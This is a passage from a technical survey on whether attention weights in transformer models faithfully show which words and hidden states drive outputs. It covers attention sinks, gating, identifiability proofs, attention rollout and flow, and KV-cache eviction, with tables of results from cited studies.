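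Besides absorbing spare weight, a sink may cancel part of what other tokens contribute to a head's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the value vectors of sinks tend to point against those of meaningful tokens. Suppose a sink's value vector has length 0.5 and points in the opposite direction to another token's, which has length 4. If the head puts all its weight on the sink, its output has length 0.5. If it puts 0.89 on the sink and 0.11 on the other token, the two contributions nearly cancel. The measurements fit this pattern, since the outputs were shortest when the sink had much less than the full weight.

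### Removing sinks with a gate

If sinks exist so that heads can do nothing, giving heads another way to do nothing should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at Alibaba by adding a gate to each head. The gate multiplies the head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X contains the hidden states entering the layer, W is a learned matrix, σ is the logistic function, and ⊙ multiplies matching components. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

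| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One number per component of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same numbers for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same numbers for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Numbers always above 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

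The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that depended on the hidden state at the current position and could close almost completely. We would expect this if the sink had been acting as a gate. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) confirmed that gates computed from the current hidden state remove sinks, while gates that depend only on the position or on the original token do not.

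In the version with gated value vectors, the largest hidden-state components fell from about 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention. Qiu and colleagues concluded that an attention sink can form without extremely large hidden states, although the pattern in Llama-2 might suggest otherwise.

Another remedy is to add to the softmax a learned score that belongs to no token and can absorb spare weight. In tests for *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), this worked in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The final design omitted the extra score. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) treats sinks, extra scores and gates computed from the current position as three ways for a head to abstain.

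Gates add another factor that attention weights leave out, even though they make heat maps look cleaner. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the average gate value was 0.116. A head might give 90 per cent of its weight to one word, and the gate might then multiply the result by almost zero. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) proves that, during training, a gate can also shrink the gradient that reaches an attended position's value vector, even if the attention weights stay the same. A gate with one number per head doesn't change the order of the contributions within that head, but a gate with a separate number for each component can change it by shutting off the components in which the most-attended vector is large.

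### Different weights with exactly the same sum

Different weights can give the same sum even if all the vectors are long and clearly different. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that many sets of weights can give exactly the same output vector for a transformer head, in which case nothing later in the model can distinguish them. This result is stronger than what was shown in the dispute of 2019, where the alternative weights preserved only the model's final output.

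Let a be the row of n attention weights at one position, and let T be the matrix whose n rows are the transformed vectors f(x_j). The head's output is aT. The proof looks for a change u to the weights that meets three conditions:

- uT = 0, so that the output stays the same.
- The entries of u sum to 0, so that the new weights still sum to 1.
- No entry of a + u is negative.

If each value vector has d_v components, T has rank at most d_v, so the condition uT = 0 amounts to at most d_v independent equations. Requiring the entries of u to sum to zero adds one more. With n unknowns, the solutions form a space of at least n − d_v − 1 dimensions. Softmax weights are always above zero, so scaling u down enough keeps the new weights from becoming negative. Once n is greater than d_v + 1, infinitely many other sets of weights therefore give the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 components,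 so this applies to texts of 66 tokens or more.

If three hidden states have one-component value vectors of 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 2. The middle state has three times the weight of either of the others, but removing it and rescaling the remaining weights to 0.5 each still gives 2.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the alternatives differ much from the original weights. If one position has nearly all the weight, an alternative has to move weight from it to other positions, which works only if the other vectors can average to that position's vector. A sharply focused head may therefore have only trivial alternatives.

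Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They project a onto the space of all u with uT = 0, subtract the result, and call the remainder effective attention. For BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention in texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer. The peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers disappeared. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding, since the projection removes any weight on a vector that is exactly zero. However, effective attention can be negative, so its values are no longer shares of a total.

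Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. The scores are dot products of queries and keys with d_k components, so the matrix of scores for a whole text has rank at most d_k. The logarithm of a weight gives its score, up to a constant for each row, so one can check whether any queries and keys could have produced a given alternative set of weights. They trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB, sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternatives for each. Every alternative required a score matrix of full rank, which is above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

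This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a model may never produce the weights that an outside search finds. But a random matrix almost always has full rank, so the experiment could easily have missed lower-rank alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights may still not be unique.

Shorter keys may help by making it harder to change the attention weights without changing the output. If a text's keys and values are fixed, the weights at one position depend only on the d_k numbers in its query, while keeping the output the same imposes up to d_v conditions. When d_k is smaller than d_v, the query usually has too few numbers to meet all the conditions with different weights.

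Bhardwaj and colleagues tested shorter keys and value vectors with 512 components, as many as the longest text had tokens. Neither change hurt accuracy in their small classifiers. On IMDB, the usual design scored 80.3 per cent with 64-component keys and 88.4 with one-component keys. With long value vectors, these scores rose to 87.7 and 88.8. The tasks were simple, and the results don't show that a large language model could work with such short keys. Value vectors with as many components as a text has tokens also become impractical when texts have many thousands of tokens.

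### States that push against the output

Attention weights have no sign, so a heavily attended state may also be evidence against the model's decision. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They removed the token or image region with the largest weight and checked whether the model became more confident in its original decision. If it did, the removed item had been evidence against that decision, and they counted a violation. To limit the effect of unfamiliar inputs, they averaged over three ways of removing the item.

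They repeated the test after multiplying the attention weights by their gradients, and after multiplying them by only the sign or only the size of the gradients. For explanations that can be negative, a violation means that the sign was wrong. The figures are percentages of cases with a violation, and VQA 2.0 consists of questions about images:

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
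| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the direction of the effect were random, about half the cases would be violations, so attention does better than chance but not by much on VQA 2.0. In one Yelp review that the model classified as negative, attention gave positive weights to words about both good service and horrible garbage. Multiplying attention by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, did not help, because lengths are never negative.

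The two middle rows show that the missing sign is only part of the problem. Multiplying by the sign leaves the same item ranked first and only labels it as supporting or opposing, and that label was still wrong in 16 to 27 per cent of cases. Multiplying by the size can change which item ranks first, and on AG News this alone cut violations from 28 to 7 per cent. Much of the improvement there came from choosing an item with more influence.

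The full product does well partly because its gradient estimates the same change in confidence that the test measures. This estimate becomes less reliable in deeper models. Liu and colleagues found that violations increased for almost all methods as they added layers after the attention step. The test counts any increase in confidence as a violation, however small, so the percentages don't show how much the opposing states mattered.

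### Information in the pattern of weights

A model's choice of which state to attend to can carry information even when the state's content does not, as with the four meaningless tokens that Bai and colleagues added to film reviews. They call this a combinatorial shortcut. Removing the most-attended token could change such a model's output a great deal, so the token matters by a removal test, but a reader learns nothing about the verdict from the token's content.

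They compare the shortcut to a problem in studies that don't assign treatments at random. A comparison of uranium miners with other people might find that mining does no harm to health, because unusually strong people become miners. Similarly, the later layers of a model receive each text only with the attention weights computed for it, never with random ones, so they can learn to infer the answer from the weights themselves.

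One remedy is to train the later layers with random attention weights, freeze those layers, and only then train the attention mechanism. The other is to train as usual but give each example the weight P(y)/P(y|m), where y is the label and m is the attention pattern. Suppose the two labels are equally common overall, but 90 of the 100 texts with a certain pattern are positive. Each positive text then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each negative text gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weights in each group add up to 50, so the pattern no longer predicts the label.

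The table gives the percentage of attention on the four added tokens. Equal weights over the nine tokens that the model could attend to would put 44 per cent there:

| Later layers | Training | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | ordinary | 68.3 | 93.5 |
| | random weights first | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| | reweighted examples | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Network that uses word order | ordinary | 17.0 | 85.2 |
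| | random weights first | 2.6 | 15.7 |
| | reweighted examples | 20.5 | 20.8 |

Both remedies greatly reduced attention to the added tokens in negative reviews and made the two classes more alike. The experiment makes the shortcut unusually easy because it supplies four constant tokens and keeps the model from attending to most of each review.

Bai and colleagues also found signs of the shortcut in a more realistic setting, a method called L2X that trains an attention mechanism to explain another model. L2X selects ten words from a film review, and the researchers then test whether the other model reaches the same decision from those words alone as from the full review. When the attention mechanism also received that decision as input, the selected words reproduced it only 48.8 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The mechanism had tended to select common words such as *and*, which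 could encode the decision for L2X's own later layers but gave the other model no useful information. Training first with random attention weights raised the figure to 97.1 per cent, and reweighting the examples instead raised it to 94.3.

Neither remedy worked on every dataset. On images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, random weights lowered the score from 94.9 to 66.3 per cent, while reweighting raised it to 99.8. On Yelp reviews, random weights did better, scoring 99.0 per cent against 87.7 for reweighting. Bai and colleagues suggest that the later layers learn little from random weights on images because a few random pixels rarely reveal a digit, whereas a few random words often reveal a review's sentiment.

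## Does a hidden state still represent the word at its position?

A heat map of attention weights is accurate only if each hidden state mainly represents the word at its position. Encoders are designed to combine words with their context, so the heat map can mislead even when the weights rank the hidden states correctly.

### How *not* reaches the state at *good*

Suppose a recurrent encoder reads *film not good* from left to right. Each hidden state holds two numbers: the sentiment at that position, and a flag that is 1 if the word is a negation. *Film* produces (0, 0) and *not* produces (0, 1). *Good* would produce (2, 0) after most words, but because the previous flag is 1, the encoder reverses the sign and produces (−2, 0). The scoring function gives higher scores to strong sentiment of either sign. The first number of the context vector is −1.6. The decoder applies the logistic function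 to it and outputs 0.17, which classifies the text as negative.

| Token | Attention weight | Output after removing its hidden state | Output after deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| not | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Attention ranks the hidden states well. Removing the state at *good* changes the output by 0.33, while removing either of the others changes it by only 0.02. But the heat map shades *not* as faintly as *film*, even though deleting the word *not* and running the encoder again changes the output by 0.69, about twice as much as deleting *good*.

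Huang and Chan (2026) discuss a real, long negative film review containing the phrase *very little positive* in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Attention and several other explanation methods tended to highlight *positive* or a word near it, and could miss the phrase that explains the verdict.

### How much of a state comes from its own word

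Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT in 2019. They took the gradient of each hidden state with respect to each input token and converted the sizes of these gradients into shares. The contribution of token i to the state at position j in layer l is

c_ij = ‖∂h_j^l/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h_j^l/∂x_k‖

They computed these shares for 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens:

| Layer | Median contribution of a state's own token | States to which another token contributed more |
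|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Even in the last layer, a state's own token typically had about six times the 1.7 per cent share it would have if all 58 tokens contributed equally. But nearly 90 per cent of the influence came from other tokens. Near neighbours contributed the most at every depth, while distant words gained influence in the later layers.

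The tokens nevertheless remained easy to identify. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to convert each hidden state back into its original token vector, then picked the closest token in the same input. In the last layer this found the right token 93 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because a word can be identified from its state even when most of the state's content depends on other words. In the *film not good* example, a sentiment of size 2 always means the word was *good*, but the sign depends on *not*. Recovering a word from a state is therefore weak support for a heat map.

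Meister and colleagues asked in 2021 whether a hidden state could be linked mainly to any single word, even one at another position. With p_i as word i's share of the influence on a state, and n as the number of words, they calculated the normalized entropy

−Σ p_i log p_i / log n

The normalized entropy of the words' influence is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same amount. For a BiLSTM with ordinary softmax attention, it averaged 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. In a 179-token review, 0.71 is equivalent to about 40 words sharing the influence equally, and in a 19-token sentence, 0.93 is equivalent to about 15. Small two-layer transformer encoders scored 0.76, 0.48 and 0.73 on the same datasets.

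Mixing also occurs in models that process images. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, measured how sensitive a vision transformer's output was to a visual concept in each image patch's hidden state. This sensitivity varied a lot between patches in early layers but became more uniform in deeper ones. They suggest that attention spreads the concept to patches that don't show it. Meanwhile, the attention used for classification became more concentrated on a few patches. A late-layer attention map can therefore point to a precise location even though the model has already spread the evidence across the image.

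### Comparing words with hidden states in the same models

Jain and Wallace's weak correlations could have come from the attention layer or from the encoder. Meister and colleagues separated these explanations by measuring the importance of both words and hidden states in the same models. These are the mean values of Kendall's τ between softmax attention and each measure:

| Encoder and dataset | Gradients, words | Gradients, hidden states | Leave-one-out, words | Leave-one-out, hidden states |
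|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The BiLSTM results show that most of the problem lies in the encoder. The attention weights agree fairly well with the ranking of hidden states but poorly with the ranking of words. If they had agreed equally poorly with both, they would have been a bad description even of the attention layer. Someone who wants to know which words matter therefore has to change the encoder or trace the influence back through it, because improving the attention layer alone won't help much.

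Attention weights are bound to agree somewhat with hidden-state importance, because a state's effect grows with its weight. The leave-one-out column is more informative, since the effect of removing a state also depends on how much it differs from the rest. By that measure, the transformers are an exception, as their attention was a poor guide to which hidden states mattered and, on IMDB and SST, agreed slightly better with the importance of words than with that of hidden states. The good agreement in BiLSTMs therefore can't be assumed for other encoders.

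Meister and colleagues also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training with a BiLSTM on IMDB. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when they changed only the attention, but stayed at 0.90 when they trained a whole new model. They infer that the new encoder had placed the information in other hidden states.

### Training the encoder to preserve each word

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) changed the encoder. They suspected that a BiLSTM trained only to classify texts has no reason to keep information about individual words, and they tried four remedies:

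- joining each word's vector to its hidden state
- adding the word's vector to its hidden state, as a residual connection does
- penalising the squared distance between the two vectors, which they call tying
- hiding 15 per cent of the words during training and making the encoder predict them as well as the class

To check the effect, they clustered word vectors and hidden states and estimated the mutual information between them. This differs from the measure of Wen and colleagues, which relates hidden states to the output. They also shuffled the trained attention weights and recorded how far F1 fell. The table compares the ordinary and tied models with additive attention, with F1 in per cent and mutual information for the most frequent words:

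| Dataset | Mutual information, ordinary | Mutual information, tied | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss of F1 after shuffling, ordinary | Loss of F1 after shuffling, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 | 4.87 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 1.94 | 4.08 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 | 3.99 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 2.46 | 5.19 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
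| Anemia | 3.71 | 4.24 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying made the output depend much more on how the attention weights were distributed, and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. Predicting hidden words had a similar effect on the output, but lowered F1 by up to 2.7 points.

Higher mutual information doesn't seem to be the reason. Adding the word's vector to the hidden state raised mutual information on IMDB to 5.00, almost as high as tying did. But Tutek and Šnajder report that this model performed much like the one that joined the two vectors, and shuffling the joined model's weights lowered its score by only 14.0 points, about the same as in the ordinary model. Adding the word to a state makes the word recoverable without removing context. Tying also penalises a state for moving away from its word, which leaves less room for context.

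Tutek and Šnajder compared the ordinary and tied models by passing each hidden state through the decoder by itself. In one SST sentence, most states in the ordinary model, including those at neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, so the encoder had spread the predicted sentiment to almost every position. Across correctly classified AG News texts, the average state gave the predicted class a probability of 0.89 in the ordinary model and 0.62 in the tied one, where 0.5 would mean no evidence either way.

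Deeper encoders seem to make the problem worse. In preliminary tests on IMDB, shuffling lowered an ordinary LSTM's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. For the tied models, the drop shrank from 43.3 points to 21.3 with three layers, so tying still helped, but less. Tutek and Šnajder showed that tying makes the weights matter more to the output, but not that the weights rank the words correctly, because they didn't check whether deleting the most-attended words changed the tied models' outputs the most.

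### Following influence back through the layers

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and trace the hidden states back to the words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this from attention weights alone. Both average the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix W. To account for the residual connection, they replace W with

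A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix, so every position gives half of its weight to itself.

Take a two-layer transformer that reads *not good* followed by a marker, and classifies the text from the marker's final state. Suppose these are the weights, rounded to one decimal place:

| Layer and position | Weight on *not* | Weight on *good* | Weight on marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, *not* | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
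| Layer 1, *good* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, marker | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, marker | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A heat map of the second layer shows no weight on *not*. After the adjustment for the residual connection, the marker in layer 2 draws 0.4 from the state at *good* and 0.6 from its own earlier state. In layer 1, the state at *good* draws 0.4 from *not* and 0.6 from *good*, and the marker's state draws 0.2 from *good* and 0.8 from itself.

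Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products for each word. *Not* gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, *good* gets 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the marker gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. For the whole text, this is the same as multiplying the layers' matrices.

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the maximum flow between the final state and each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. *Not* gets 0.4, the marker gets 0.6, and *good* gets 0.6, with 0.4 through its own state and 0.2 through the marker's. These values don't sum to 1 because each word's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available.

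Both methods assign some influence to *not*, but neither can show that it reverses the sentiment. In this example, *not* reaches the marker only through the state at *good*, and the residual adjustment attributes at least half of that state to *good*. Rollout therefore cannot rank *not* above *good*, even if deleting *not* would reverse the verdict. Both methods also count a large weight on an attention sink as influence, no matter how short the sink's value vector is.

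### How well do rollout and flow work?

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation with this change was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, which we would expect if later layers do worse because their states no longer represent single words. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, the three methods' correlations with gradients were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

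Flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

In more recent removal tests, rollout mostly does worse than other methods. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) removed the highest-ranked tokens from texts classified by BERT and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability over different amounts of removal. On Yelp, the drop was 0.28 for rollout, 0.41 for last-layer attention and 0.69 for the paper's own method, which also uses gradients. On IMDB, rollout and last-layer attention both scored 0.34, and the best method scored 0.74. Rollout also gives the same ranking for every class, because the attention weights don't depend on which class is being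 explained.

The results for images vary more. Rollout scored lowest of four methods in the patch-removal tests of *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), with 0.27 on ImageNet against 0.38 for the best. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), its maps were stable but nearly flat, and their correlation with the effects of changing the image was about zero. Rollout did better in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), where it scored 0.22 on a deletion test, against 0.48 for random rankings and 0.49 for the gradient-based method Grad-CAM (lower is better). On a second dataset, a method that masks random parts of the image did better than rollout.

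Language models that generate text pose a special difficulty, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that this would bias both methods towards the beginning of a text. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, found that in Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Their explanation is that information from an early token has more routes to the answer. In a model with L layers, the number of routes from a token d positions back is

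C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 28 layers there are 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Rollout adds up all these routes, and its rankings also largely followed position.

This bias also complicates theoretical work. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, in models of this kind, the context of every token converges towards the first token as layers are added. But *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that such studies track context with rollout, which shows how attention routes information rather than how much a token influences the prediction.

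Jin and colleagues instead score each token by its single shortest route. The length of each step is 1 divided by its adjusted weight, and the token's score is 1 divided by the total length of its shortest route. In the *not good* example, the shortest route from *not* has length 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, for a score of 0.20, and the shortest route from *good* has length 2.5 + 1.67 = 4.17, for a score of 0.24.

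They tested this on 576 prompts with four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, replacing tokens and measuring the change in the answer's score. The method's rank correlation with these effects averaged between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the dataset, and the method beat rollout and flow on every dataset. The effects were noisy, since two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71.

In 94 to 100 per cent of prompts, the best route from the token containing the answer stayed at that token's position until it jumped directly to the position where the model answered. This suggests that the hidden states there still represented the token when the model read them. But the prompts asked for a letter or word the model could copy from the text. For a verdict that depends on *not good*, the model has to combine words, so there may be no single position that represents the evidence.

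## Do attention weights show which states matter in today's language models?

Attention weights in current language models help show which parts of a text affect the output, but averaging them over all heads often obscures this information. Methods that learn which heads to rely on can trace an answer to the passages it is based on. Systems that save memory by discarding states that receive little attention work well until they have to discard most of the text. At that point, they do much better if they also estimate how discarding a state would change the output. Raising or lowering the attention on particular words has rarely improved a model's answers.

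### Hundreds of heads, and a path around each one

The film-review classifier has one attention weight for each hidden state. Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, so every earlier position has 672 weights when the model predicts the next token. One head may give a position nearly all of its attention while the others give it almost none. Each layer also computes a new hidden state at every position, so there is no single set of states to rank.

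Because of the residual connections, the final state at the position where the model predicts the next token is a sum:

x_final = x_0 + Σ (attention output of layer l + feed-forward output of layer l)

where x_0 is the vector of the token at that position and the sum runs over all layers. The weights in one attention layer directly affect only one term, so a word can influence the prediction through layer 5 even if every head in layer 20 ignores it.

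Kadem and Zheng add that later parts of a model can compensate for a removed head, so a small effect from removing it does not prove that the model wasn't using it. In 2019 studies they review, the heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important. Heads that put high weights on neighbouring tokens were among the easiest to remove, while some heads with lower average attention were essential for handling rare words.

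Outside researchers can read attention weights only in open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The direct evidence therefore comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, some of them several years old. The strongest commercial models may behave differently.

### Raising attention to function words

Articles, prepositions and punctuation marks may help a language model carry context from one part of a sentence to the next. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether giving these function words more attention would help. They added the same constant δ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With δ = 2, the largest value they tried, mean attention on function words five tokens back rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

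| Model | Heads | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 10 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 512 | 2 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 672 | 2 | worse by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 768 | 5 | better by up to 2.8 points at short distances, worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones |

For OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive. They call the result for LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary because it is based on two seeds.

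The lack of improvement doesn't show that the weights have no effect. Training has already adjusted the weights to predict text well, so changing them will usually help little even if the output depends heavily on them. A uniform bias may also help in some heads and hurt in others.

The experiment may also not have measured predictions directly. The changes are in percentage points of "degradation", which Dangal and Shakya define in an earlier experiment as the fall in attention with distance. If the term means the same here, the results describe the attention pattern and not the quality of the predictions.

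The shift in attention is smaller than the formula suggests, too. A δ of 2 multiplies a function word's odds against any other word by e², or about 7.4. If function words together hold a share P of a head's attention, the weight of each one grows by a factor of

7.4 / (1 + 6.4 P)

This factor is as low as 1.2 only if P is about 0.8, so either function words already held most of the attention or the reported averages include other positions. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only at a distance of five tokens, so it may have been weaker at 40 to 90 tokens, where they also saw no benefit.

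Their second argument is that the rate at which a model's attention falls with distance does not predict how well it retrieves a fact. But in their results, the models whose attention fell less did better. At a distance of 80 tokens, average attention was 92 per cent below its level at five tokens in GPT-2, 90 per cent below in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82 per cent below in OPT-1.3B. In a test where the model had to prefer the right name to three wrong ones at that distance, the three models succeeded in 10, 58.5 and 84 per cent of trials respectively. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, especially as GPT-2 is about a tenth of the size of the others, but these results don't support the claim that there is none.

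### More attention on wrong answers

In more recent models, attention can accompany an error without clearly causing it. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models often answered no when X was false.

For each false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. This share was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all ten models. The difference was statistically significant in nine, and remained so after they controlled for the length of the claim.

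One natural explanation is that attending to the claim leads a model to check whether it is true, instead of answering the question. To test this, Nguyen and Salim lowered the scores of the claim's tokens in every head while the model wrote its answer. They tried four strengths on 50 questions, kept the best one for each model, and measured accuracy on the remaining questions. These are the results for five of the models, with accuracy averaged over true and false claims:

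| Model | Attention on false claims, right answers | Attention on false claims, wrong answers | Accuracy, normal attention | Accuracy, lowered attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 7.1% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 2.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 40.1% | 37.7% |

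Lowering attention to the claim clearly improved only Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on false claims rose from 59 to 71 per cent, and in a separate task it could still judge whether the claims were true almost as well as before, so it had not just become more likely to answer yes. In that model, attention to the claim seems to cause some of the errors. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had the largest relative difference in attention between right and wrong answers, but lowering the attention did not help it at all.

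The correlation alone could not have distinguished these two models. A tendency to check facts might cause both the extra attention and the wrong answer, and reducing the attention would then leave the tendency in place. There is good evidence for such a tendency. When Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for prompts with *believe*, *think*, *suppose* and *am certain*.

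The failed interventions also don't prove that attention to the claim was irrelevant. They blocked only direct attention from the answer to the claim. The other prompt tokens still attended to the claim, so their hidden states could pass its content to the answer.

### Discarding little-attended states

Memory-saving systems provide a larger test of whether attention weights can rank states by importance. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text. The parameters of the small model Phi-3-mini take up about 7 GB, while its cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 GB (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026, *DropKV*).

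Many systems therefore discard part of the cache, commonly the entries that have received the least attention. If attention ranks the stored states correctly, this should barely change the output. In *H2O* (2023), an early example, each head keeps a fixed number of "heavy hitters", the tokens with the most accumulated attention, and an equal number of the most recent tokens. Whenever the model writes a new token, the oldest recent token is no longer protected and the head discards one heavy hitter. SnapKV (2024) ranks the tokens of a long prompt by the attention they receive from positions near the prompt's end.

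Zhang and colleagues show that the formula for Serrano and Smith's removals also applies when a head discards an entry, with value vectors in place of hidden states. Discarding an entry with weight a moves the head's output by a / (1 − a) times the distance between the entry's value vector and that output. Suppose attention ranks two entries equally, with a weight of 0.02 each, but their value vectors are 0.5 and 5 away from the head's output. Discarding the first moves the output by about 0.01, and discarding the second moves it by about 0.10.

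The formula also explains why discarding an attention sink can do damage even if its value vector is zero. Suppose a sink holds 90 per cent of a head's attention. Removing it and rescaling makes every other weight ten times as large, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a lot. The sink therefore matters a great deal by this removal test, although it contributes no content.

Several systems now take value vectors into account. *AhaKV* (2025) adjusts the accumulated attention by the squared length of each value vector, smoothed over neighbouring tokens. The formula suggests that length is only a rough substitute for distance from the head's output, because a long vector close to that output is safe to discard. *CriticalKV* (2025) combines attention with the value vectors as transformed by the head's output matrix. Adding this criterion to three existing systems more than halved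 the average performance loss from compression across three models and 29 datasets.

Choosing many entries to discard at once is harder, because their effects can add up or cancel. Finding the set that changes the head's output least is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. Zhang and colleagues instead score each entry separately and discard those with the lowest scores. In tests on versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, using sets small enough to search completely, this typically changed the head's output by no more than 1.16 times the smallest possible change. Their system was the most accurate of those they compared when it kept only 5 or 10 per cent of the cache.

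A head's output is still several steps away from the model's prediction. In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect on the prediction itself. They calculate how each attention layer's output would change, add these changes to the final hidden state, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The estimate ignores how later layers would react to the changes.

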